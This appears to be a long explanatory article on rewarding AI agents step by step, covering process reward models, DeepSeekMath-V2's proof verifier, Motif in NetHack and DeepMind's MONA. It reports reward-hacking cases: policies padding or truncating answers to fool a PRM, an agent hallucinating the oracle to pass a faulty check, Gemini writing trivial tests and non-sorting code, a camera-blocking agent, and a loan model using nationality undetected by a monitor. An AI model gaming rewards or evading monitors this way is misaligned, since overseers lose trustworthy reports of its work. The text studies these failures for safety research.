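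w_i = exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The experiments use T = 0.1. At that value, if three steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the second step gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, so the weighted rewards add up to almost exactly the minimum, 0.1.

In one experiment, a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K was used to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. It had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach a problem, which the PRM scored highly, and to stop before the calculations, where it risked low scores.

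With the minimum, the model reached 49.3 per cent, close to the 48.3 per cent from rewarding final answers alone, and it needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Using both rewards, with answers available for a tenth of the problems, gave 53.3 per cent, but most of that gain came from AMC23, a small competition set where the score rose from 60 to 82.5. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. Two other base models improved more evenly with the combined rewards, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the overall increase.

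Even with the minimum, the policy eventually exploited the PRM whenever there were no answers to check against. At step 270, the PRM's scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step as it comes, so its scores couldn't reflect that the rest of the solution was missing. Hiding later text from a judge is often an advantage because it prevents hindsight, but it also makes this failure possible.

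A different way of computing the average for comparison penalised responses with many steps. Instead of padding, the policy learned to write its entire solution as one very long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to judge. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) also reports policies whose accuracy had stopped improving even though their PRM scores were near-perfect.

Checking a few answers did not fully solve the problem. In a run with doubled step rewards, the policy started producing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. These responses passed the answer check, and the PRM's training data contained no such text. Training collapsed within five updates.

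### Why DeepSeek gave up step rewards

DeepSeek had itself experimented with step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version of its training method in which a process reward model (PRM) gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step. DeepSeek trained R1 instead using checks of final answers and formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons.

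- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

The developers still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search. They object to the resources PRMs require and the risk they pose during long training runs, but say their own failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

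Only the first two reasons are specific to reasoning steps. The third applies to any learned judge, and DeepSeek avoided both process and outcome learned reward models for reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues' experiments support the third reason. Their policy began exploiting the PRM after 270 training steps, while R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning, trained for 10,400. Both used 512 responses per training step. The models and problems differ too much for a direct comparison, but a method that works for a few hundred steps is of limited use if the intended run is nearly forty times as long.

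Checking only final answers also worked well, raising R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. This left open how to handle problems with no final answer to check.

### Grading whole proofs

When a problem asks for a proof, the statement to be proved is given, so a grader has to judge the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then labelled them valid. They trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as rewards for the model that writes the proofs.

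The grader, called the verifier, follows a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for each score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. The verifier has no reference solution. It lists the problems it finds, then gives the score. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs for its training, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs.

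This reward did not penalize trace errors by the verifier itself. A verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a score of 0 but justify the score with errors that weren't in the proof. The researchers therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.

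The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward, apart from a check of the format, is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The model gets more reward for admitting errors than for denying them, and the most for fixing them. A worthless proof gets 0 if the model claims it is perfect, but 0.24 if the model accurately lists the faults and gives itself a 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

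As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and had the second grader check every error it reported. A proof got a low label only if the second grader confirmed enough of these errors, and a 1 if it confirmed none. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

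The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. The model used a lot of computing to produce them. It started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

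This design avoids many of the problems that had discouraged DeepSeek from using step rewards. Nobody has to define a step, because the score covers the whole proof. DeepSeek did accept having to retrain the judge repeatedly, which it had earlier counted as a drawback. The verifier has to read the individual steps to find errors, but the reward is a single number per proof, which doesn't show where a mistake is. That location appears in the verifier's written report, which the model can use when revising a proof.

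### One turn of an agent at a time

Agents that repair software or use websites work in turns. In each turn, the agent issues a command and the computer returns a result. An AI judge can score each turn much as a PRM scores each line, but the developer has to decide whether the judge sees the result.

Suppose an AI agent is fixing a program that crashes on empty files. It reads the error message, finds the function that opens files and adds a check for empty ones. Then the tests fail because a test server is down. A judge that sees only the proposed edit would probably approve it, while one that also sees the failed tests may mark it down. If the agent had instead made a careless edit that happened to pass, the first judge might mark it down and the second might approve it. The second judge has more information about whether the edit worked, but its scores also depend partly on luck.

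Earlier turns also matter. Xiao and Zhu point out that a reply in a conversation can be correct and still not fit what came before. A judge that grades single turns can also miss an omission, such as never running the tests, just as the PRM missed that no solution came after "Thank you".

### The four questions

| | Whole-response AI feedback | Fine-grained rewards for long answers | PURE | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
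|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | The response, or its final summary | A phrase, a sentence or the whole response | A written step, given the steps before it | The whole proof and the model's assessment of it |
| Who gives the score? | A model trained on another model's comparisons | Models trained on human labels | A model trained on human step labels | A model trained on experts' scores, later on automatic labels |
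| Does it use what happened afterwards? | The judge reads the finished text | Yes, the judge can read later sentences | No, apart from the collection of the labels | The judge reads the finished proof |
| How far back does training carry it? | To every token | To earlier tokens | From the worst step to all steps before it | To every token |

In R1's version of whole-response feedback, the helpfulness model scores only the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. But the reasoning tokens that led to the summary receive the same reward, so training still changes them even though the helpfulness model doesn't evaluate them.

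## Motif: a game agent rewarded by a language model's preferences

A judge that scores an agent turn by turn can evaluate each command or its result. In Motif, a method for training game-playing agents, the judge evaluates only results. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had the language model Llama 2 compare short messages that a game prints when something happens, then fitted a reward to Llama 2's choices and trained an agent on it. The agent played well, but on one task it learned to pass the test for reaching its goal without going near the goal.

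The game was NetHack, first released in 1987. The player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters, collects equipment and goes down level by level in search of an amulet. Death ends the game. An agent that plays at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so it learns almost nothing if it is rewarded only for reaching that goal.

### The ancestor: human preferences over short clips

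The recipe is older than language-model judges. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward to the answers while the agent trained on it. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it:

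P(clip 1 over clip 2) = exp(Σr in clip 1) / (exp(Σr in clip 1) + exp(Σr in clip 2))

One judgment about a clip therefore helps fit a separate reward for every moment of it. With 700 comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to write a formula for.

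People's judgments sometimes worked better than the game's own reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent driving at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their preferences beat an agent trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues also found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the fitted reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys. The same risk applies to Motif because it collects all its comparisons before the agent starts training.

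### Llama 2 compares two messages

About 10 to 20 per cent of NetHack's screens carry a message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues recorded games by a standard NetHack agent at regular intervals while it trained for a billion steps to maximise the score. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens from these recordings. For each pair, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 processed the two messages, wrote some background on NetHack and what each message implied, and then output 1, 2 or none to indicate which screen it preferred. In the default prompt, the researchers instructed it to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down.

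The language model received the message without any picture of the game, any actions, or anything from before or after it. Its judgment would therefore be the same whether the agent opened a door on purpose or by accidentally bumping into it.

In one comparison printed in the paper, the first message reports a staircase up and an orcish helm, and the second is "It's solid stone." Llama 2 chose the first, reasoning that the helm might help in combat and the staircase might let the player go deeper. The choice is sensible, but a staircase up leads back towards the surface, so the judge itself made something like a trace error. In another comparison, between an empty message and "It's solid stone.", it chose neither.

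### From choices to a reward

The second phase fits a small neural network that reads a message and gives it a score r. When the judge chose one of the messages, the penalty is the usual one, minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability P of that choice. When it chose neither, the penalty is

−½ log P(1 over 2) − ½ log P(2 over 1)

For an answer of "none", the penalty is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together. The loss is the average penalty over all pairs.

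Suppose the network starts with a score of 0.2 for the staircase message and 0.4 for the stone message (all scores here are invented). It then gives the judge's choice, the staircase message, a probability of 0.45, and the penalty is 0.80. Training raises the staircase score and lowers the stone score. After many comparisons, the scores might be 2.6 and 0.2, which give a probability of 0.92 and a penalty of 0.09.

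These scores can't serve as rewards yet, because preferences leave the zero point open. Klissarov and colleagues first rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the reward for a message m as

r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, otherwise 0

Here ε is the median score, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If the fitted scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and their median after rescaling is 0, the two messages earn the following rewards.

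| Message | Fitted score | Rescaled score | Reward, first time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase and helm | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Solid stone | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold removes noise from imperfect judgments, but it also discards useful ones. "You kick the kitten" and "You collapse under your load" are among the messages with the lowest scores. After the threshold, both earn 0, the same as bumping into a wall, so the agent gets no penalty for kicking the kitten or collapsing.

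The division by N³ was essential, because without it the agent fell into endless loops. The judge favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is good strategy in NetHack, but the agent's controls did not let it use them. With the division, repeating a message for ever adds only about 20 per cent to its first reward, since 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 and so on come to about 0.2.

### Results in the game

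In the third phase, an agent trains with PPO on a weighted sum of Motif's reward and the game's:

r = α₁ r_int + α₂ r_game

Setting α₂ to 0 leaves only Motif's reward. An agent trained this way reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and adding the score to the reward improved the result further. The agent trained on the score alone hurried to the deeper levels of the dungeon, where points are plentiful and monsters are dangerous. The agent trained on Motif's reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and survived longer.

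The result is striking, though the score was not entirely absent from the agent's training. The judge's default prompt described what raises the score, and the messages came from an agent that had been trained on the score. The prompt's description matters less than one might expect, since the method still performed well with a prompt that gave no hints about good play.

The differences were larger on tasks with a sparse reward. An agent rewarded only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon never succeeded, even with a standard bonus for novelty. Motif made significant progress with its own reward alone, and more when the task's reward was added. In the hardest task, the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who appears at random between levels five and nine, according to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020). No earlier method had made meaningful progress on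 this task without expert demonstrations. Motif with both rewards succeeded in about 30 per cent of games.

Motif did not perform best on every task. On the easiest descent task, reaching the second level, it learned faster than the agent trained with the novelty bonus but ended with a lower success rate.

The language model's preferences seem to matter, because when the researchers gave every message the same reward, the agent made no meaningful progress on the oracle task. Letting the language model choose the moves directly didn't work either, although the researchers say more work on the prompts might have helped.

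Success at reaching level three also rose with the size of the judge, from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. The judge's prompt could steer the agent too. Compared with the prompt without hints, telling the judge to prefer gold increased the gold collected by 106 per cent, and telling it to prefer combat increased kills by 150 per cent. Telling it to prefer going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17 per cent. As a side effect, the combat prompt made the fitted reward encourage attacks on the player's own pet.

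### A reward that resembles a value function

The messages that Motif's reward ranks highest include "The door opens." and messages about hidden passages and about boulders moved out of the way. Opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but all these events make later discoveries likely. Klissarov and colleagues therefore describe the reward as conceptually close to a value function, which gives the return an agent can expect from a state onward.

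An agent would normally have to learn such values by trial and error, from many games in which opening doors helped. Llama 2 had already learned much of this from text. In the earlier task with the key and the door, such a judge could immediately reward picking up the key, so training wouldn't have to carry the signal back over 450 steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning with subtasks, gives the comparison some support by describing a high correlation between rewards from language-model feedback and learned value functions.

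But a value is a forecast of future reward, and it is risky to reward forecasts as if they were results. An agent that opens ten doors is rewarded for all ten, even if it walks through none of them. Jia and colleagues showed the same problem with success rates. Adding up the rates could favour the worse of two methods, but adding up the changes in the rates could not.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

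The safe way to pay for prospects is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell. The designers choose a function φ that gives every state a potential, and the bonus for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γφ(s_1) − φ(s_0)] + γ[γφ(s_2) − φ(s_1)] + γ²[γφ(s_3) − φ(s_2)] = γ³φ(s_3) − φ(s_0)

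The potentials of s_1 and s_2 each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps, the return G′ with bonuses is related to the original return G by

G′ = G + γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so φ(s_0) is the same for all policies. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the term γ^T φ(s_T) vanishes if the run goes on forever, γ is below 1 and φ is bounded. If runs end, giving every final state a potential of 0 has the same effect. In either case, every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

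*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can earn a bonus by going round in a loop, although people sometimes summarise the theorem by saying that it earns nothing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every state has a potential of −10. The bonus is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = +1 at every step, including those in a loop. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to 10 under every policy, so the loop has no advantage.

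The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. The reward and bonus then add up to 0 on average for the best action and to less than 0 for any worse action, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Motif's resemblance to a value function would therefore be an excellent property if its reward were used as a potential.

Unlike potential-based shaping, Motif rewards the agent for reaching an event and subtracts nothing when the agent undoes it. Suppose an agent opens a door, closes it and opens it again. With potential-based shaping, if an open door has a potential of 1.5, a closed one has 0 and γ is 1, the bonuses are +1.5, −1.5 and +1.5. With Motif, if "The door opens." has a score of 1.5 and the message about closing falls below the threshold, the rewards are +1.5, 0 and +0.19.

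The third reward is small, so this particular loop earns the agent little. The sum still depends on the policy, because different messages have separate counts. An agent that stays near the surface to kill a newt, a gecko and a cave spider gets a full reward for each, while one that goes straight to its goal does not. The counts also make the reward depend on the history of the game, whereas φ depends only on the current state. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also warns that rewards that come from the training method instead of the task may lack the potential form and so change which policy is best.

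Such changes can be absurd. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* discusses an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles because it earned rewards for moving towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away.

Researchers have looked for ways to add arbitrary bonuses without changing the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converts any bonus into a potential, and a later analysis showing that the conversion can still change the best policy. A more cautious method shrinks the bonus during training until only the task's own reward remains. Motif's best-known failure, however, came from a flaw in the task's own reward.

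### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues found that their agent almost never left the first level when solving the oracle task. It had learned the following routine.

1. It survives on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse. The character starts to hallucinate, and the game now shows monsters as other creatures.
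3. It goes up to another monster and does not attack it, though it would normally do so.
4. At some point the game shows this monster as the oracle. The program that checks for success looks for the oracle's symbol next to the agent, finds it and declares the task complete.

When the researchers described this online, a reader who knew NetHack well doubted it could work. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so an agent would need to stand beside one for around 137 turns to have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the oracle, and a weak character would be unlikely to survive that. One of the lead authors then found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearance without using a turn, so the monster never gets a chance to attack. The agent could stand still and press Enter until the oracle appeared. Llama 2 had only compared messages, before the agent began to train, and had not suggested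 any of this.

The agent learned the routine only when trained on both the success check and Motif's reward. With Motif's reward alone, it played much as a careful person would. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unwanted behaviour when combined.

The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. The researchers tried a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, which used "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on this prompt's reward went down the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended. The two prompts gave similar results on the score task, and nobody could have predicted from those results or from the wording which prompt would lead to the trick.

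The researchers also corrected the task so that success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif with both rewards could still solve it, but less often. This lower rate is a better measure of how well the agent explores, because the agent that achieved the original 30 per cent almost never left the first level.

### Whether sensible step rewards protect against hacking

The oracle result is good evidence that rewarding an agent for sensible steps can't be relied on to keep it on a sensible route. Killing monsters and staying alive are useful on the way to the oracle, but they were just as useful on the way to the yellow mold. The agent learned skills from the dense reward and used them to get the sparse one. The weights also strongly favored the sparse reward. Success on the oracle task was worth 50 points with a weight of 10, or 500 in total, while the staircase message in the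 example would add 0.15.

The term "misalignment by composition" may overstate the dense reward's role in the failure. The success check was faulty from the start and would have rewarded any agent that hallucinated the oracle. The agent trained on the check alone probably behaved acceptably only because it was too weak to find the fault.

For the same reason, a potential-based bonus would not have reliably fixed the problem. It preserves the best policy for the original reward, and hallucinating may well be the best policy for this check, because it avoids a dangerous descent through at least four more levels. Such a bonus could have led the agent to the same trick by making it more capable.

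*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of unexpected AI behaviour, pairs this case with a similar failure in Minecraft. OpenAI had pretrained an agent on videos of human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click on a recipe and close its inventory too early, which made the item appear without being crafted, and the reward function still counted it. An agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, which contain many examples of proper crafting, did not learn to do this. Dharna and colleagues comment that greater competence may simply help an agent find new ways to exploit a faulty reward.

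The hacking occurred in one task with one faulty check, and a change of wording removed it, so it does not show that dense AI rewards generally make hacking more likely. On another measure, Motif's reward improved the agent's behaviour. Killing one's own pet raises the NetHack score, and the agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games, compared with 33.4 per cent for the agent trained on Motif's reward, although the latter figure varied widely between runs.

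### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts, and it got them from an agent already trained for a billion steps. Such an agent may not exist for a new task. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) describes ONI, a system built at Meta that removes the need to collect messages in advance. While the agent plays, a language model on a separate machine judges some of the messages the agent encounters, and the reward changes as the judgments arrive. The feedback can therefore cover new situations that the agent reaches during training, as Christiano and colleagues had recommended.

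The game runs much faster than the judge can label messages. In about 20 hours, the agent took two billion steps, while the judge labelled around 810,000 messages, or 0.04 per cent of the total. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to turn the judge's labels into rewards.

- In retrieval, the judge marks single messages as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the answers in a table. A helpful message earns 1, and a message without a label earns 0.
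- In classification, a small model learns to predict these marks, so it can also score new messages.
- In ranking, the judge compares pairs and the system fits scores to its choices, as in Motif.

Classification matched Motif on the score and on both descent tasks, and did somewhat worse on the oracle task. Ranking had no clear advantage over classification, so yes-or-no labels were enough for these tasks, without comparing messages in pairs. The researchers suggest this may be because the agents see only the early part of the game, where few kinds of message occur. Retrieval also did well, but its results fell sharply when the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the labels, while those of classification did not.

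The judge may also not need to be large, since small models can now recognise that killing a monster is progress. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

Even a much cruder reward nearly matched Motif on the standard tasks. It measured how similar the words of a message were to the words of the goal, without using a language model. When the researchers removed the division by repeat count, the agent never succeeded on the tasks they tested. The crude reward also failed when the goal required more understanding. Agents told to collect gold and not kill monsters behaved almost identically to agents told to kill monsters and not collect gold, because both goals contain nearly the same words. ONI's agents behaved differently for the two goals.

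ONI kept the original oracle task, even though Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could hack it. ONI's success rate on that task therefore doesn't distinguish agents that found the oracle from agents that hallucinated it.

A second successor, MaestroMotif, uses preferences to train separate skills. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, people describe each skill in words, a language model's feedback provides the reward for learning it, and a language model later combines the skills for new tasks without further training. On complex tasks, MaestroMotif did significantly better than agents trained specifically for each task.

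All these methods need a judge that can recognize progress. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tested Motif with a judge that had no information about the agent's task, and in one case the judge wrongly treated reaching a location as the goal. The fitted reward model correctly predicted 50.2 per cent of preferences on new pairs, no better than guessing. Motif had worked with an almost empty prompt in NetHack because Llama 2 already contained knowledge of the game.

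### The four questions

| | Human preferences over clips | Motif | ONI with classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the score attach to? | What the agent saw and did at each moment | The message in the state after the action | The message in the state after the action |
| Who gives the score? | A model trained on people's comparisons | A model trained on Llama 2's comparisons | A model trained on Llama 3.1's labels |
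| Does it use what happened afterwards? | Yes, through comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds | Only the immediate result | Only the immediate result |
| How far back does training carry it? | To earlier actions | To earlier actions | To earlier actions |

Motif scores the message the game prints after the policy acts, whereas a process reward model for mathematics scores a line the policy wrote. The same key press therefore earns a reward when the door opens and nothing when it sticks. Later events don't affect the score, so "The door opens." earns the same reward whether there is treasure behind the door or a monster that kills the agent two turns later.

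Training, however, also credits each action with the discounted rewards of everything that follows. Eating the yellow mold's corpse could therefore become more likely even if the message about it earned nothing, because the 500 points for the passed check came soon afterwards. MONA, a training method in which an overseer approves actions before their results are known, removes this effect by not counting later rewards towards earlier actions.

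## MONA: approval that may not depend on results

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a training method in which each action earns only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. The overseer, who can be a person or a model, judges without seeing the results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimisation is short-sighted because it counts only the present step, while the approval takes future usefulness into account. The method draws on Paul Christiano's earlier idea of approval-directed agents.

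MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that takes at least two actions, none of which would earn that return alone. In NetHack's oracle task, the agent earned reward by standing next to a monster while hallucinating, and neither condition earned anything without the other. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief because users rate agreement highly.

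Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, because early actions can undermine the evaluation of later ones and a long plan can lead to situations no person has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, which fails if the hack goes undetected. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't detect.

### The two objectives

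In each state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r_T]

where T is the last step and E is the average over the ways the trajectory might continue. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward, normally the environment's existing reward, and r^A is the overseer's approval. The second formula is the first with γ set to 0 and approval added. To apply it to a language model, the researchers split each trajectory into one-step episodes before the usual policy-gradient update. DeepMind's earlier PRM loop had similarly treated each step as its own episode.

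Suppose a programming agent can leave an error log on or switch it off, and later gets a higher reward if the log shows fewer errors. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the two methods compare the actions as follows.

| First action | Immediate reward | Approval | Later reward | Total for ordinary training | Total for MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
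| Switch the log off | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The overseer in this example sees little use in switching off the log, but has not recognised it as the start of a hack. The overseer's low approval is enough for MONA to discourage the action. Even if both actions got an approval of 0.5, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would still favour switching off the log. Under MONA, an action that only prepares a later hack therefore gets no reward from the hack's success. It may even get slightly less reward than the alternatives, because the agent could have spent the step on something the overseer finds useful.

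### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 in the paper states this in terms of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has such an incentive over the immediate reward, the approval and the state that directly follows its action, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive over all of them.

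The proof traces how an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the last reward. Ordinary training counts all of these rewards, so the agent has an incentive to influence every state along the way. MONA excludes the later rewards, so influencing later states doesn't increase anything that training maximises.

The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also assumes that later states do not affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before judging, the agent again has an incentive to influence later states. The method therefore requires both setting γ to 0 and barring the overseer from using results.

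Two further theorems concern performance. If the approval equals the value function of the best policy, MONA learns the best policy. If it equals the value function of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Perfect imitation would only match the expert.

But "best" here means best according to the specified reward. If that reward is faulty, the policy that maximizes it may include a hack, and an overseer who predicted the reward perfectly would approve the hack's first step. MONA's safety depends on an overseer who judges actions by what people actually want.

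### Writing tests that are too easy

In the clearest experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes ten tests for a small programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles. It then writes a program that has to pass its own tests. This setup imitates a future in which people rely on an AI system to help define what counts as success.

Another language model scores each test for whether the input is valid and the expected output is correct, but not for how well the tests cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the model's tests it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. Ten to twenty hidden tests per problem measure the program's actual quality. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad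 programmer and should write an incorrect solution.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score. That score mattered a lot because it had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests.

Over ten runs, ordinary training earned the higher reward but did worse on the hidden tests. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but the ordinarily trained version was already writing narrower tests. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and empty strings, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

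By about 500 steps, the ordinary version was hacking openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA version wrote one that sorted it. Writing "return A" instead of "return sorted(A)" saves eight characters, which adds 0.016 to the reward. The ordinary version also wrote the same test ten times, using the input 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. Later in training, the ordinary version's program returned a constant.

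All ten repeated tests were valid and correct, so the judge had no reason to mark them down. This is good evidence that step rewards don't prevent multi-step hacking if training also credits earlier steps with later rewards.

This result is weaker evidence that MONA teaches a model to write good tests. Nothing in MONA's reward encouraged broad coverage. The model probably kept its existing habit of writing varied tests because training did not discourage it. It did sample some of the easy tests during training, so it had the opportunity to learn the hack.

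The researchers also chose tasks where hacking was likely. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make hacking appear with simple training and be easy to observe. In another task, they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a series of auctions, but the agents never did so consistently. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often ordinary training leads to multi-step hacks.

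### Horizon and noise in a small world of boxes

To study longer plans, the researchers used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it records a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. It gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, so the hack earns almost twice as much reward as the intended behaviour.

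The researchers computed approval by adding random noise to the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count when training adjusts an action. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole episode is ordinary training.

With accurate approval and a horizon of 1, the agent learned to push in a single box. With long horizons, it learned to block the camera. Noisier approval made the agent fail more often at short horizons, so it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval.

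The researchers also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from their released data. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. After MONA training, it hacked in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always hacked, the policy unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA took to teach the task from scratch. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

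A developer can't easily pick a safe intermediate horizon. In a modified version of the task, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the safe horizon grew with the number of boxes. A developer who doesn't know what the hack looks like can't tell how long it takes, so they have to choose a cautious horizon.

An agent that looks further ahead doesn't always earn more reward either. In the paper's example, looking one step ahead earns 91 in total and looking two steps ahead earns −91. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on one path, and −1, 10 and −100 on the other.

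The noise result is encouraging but limited. Random errors in approval may partly cancel over many steps, but human overseers can make the same mistake repeatedly, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

### Hacking returned when approval used outcomes

In another two-step task, a language model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first wrote a summary of the application, and a monitor checked the summary for references to nationality. The model then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the opposite decision earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

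With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply lowered its score, which shows that nationality was influencing its decisions. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

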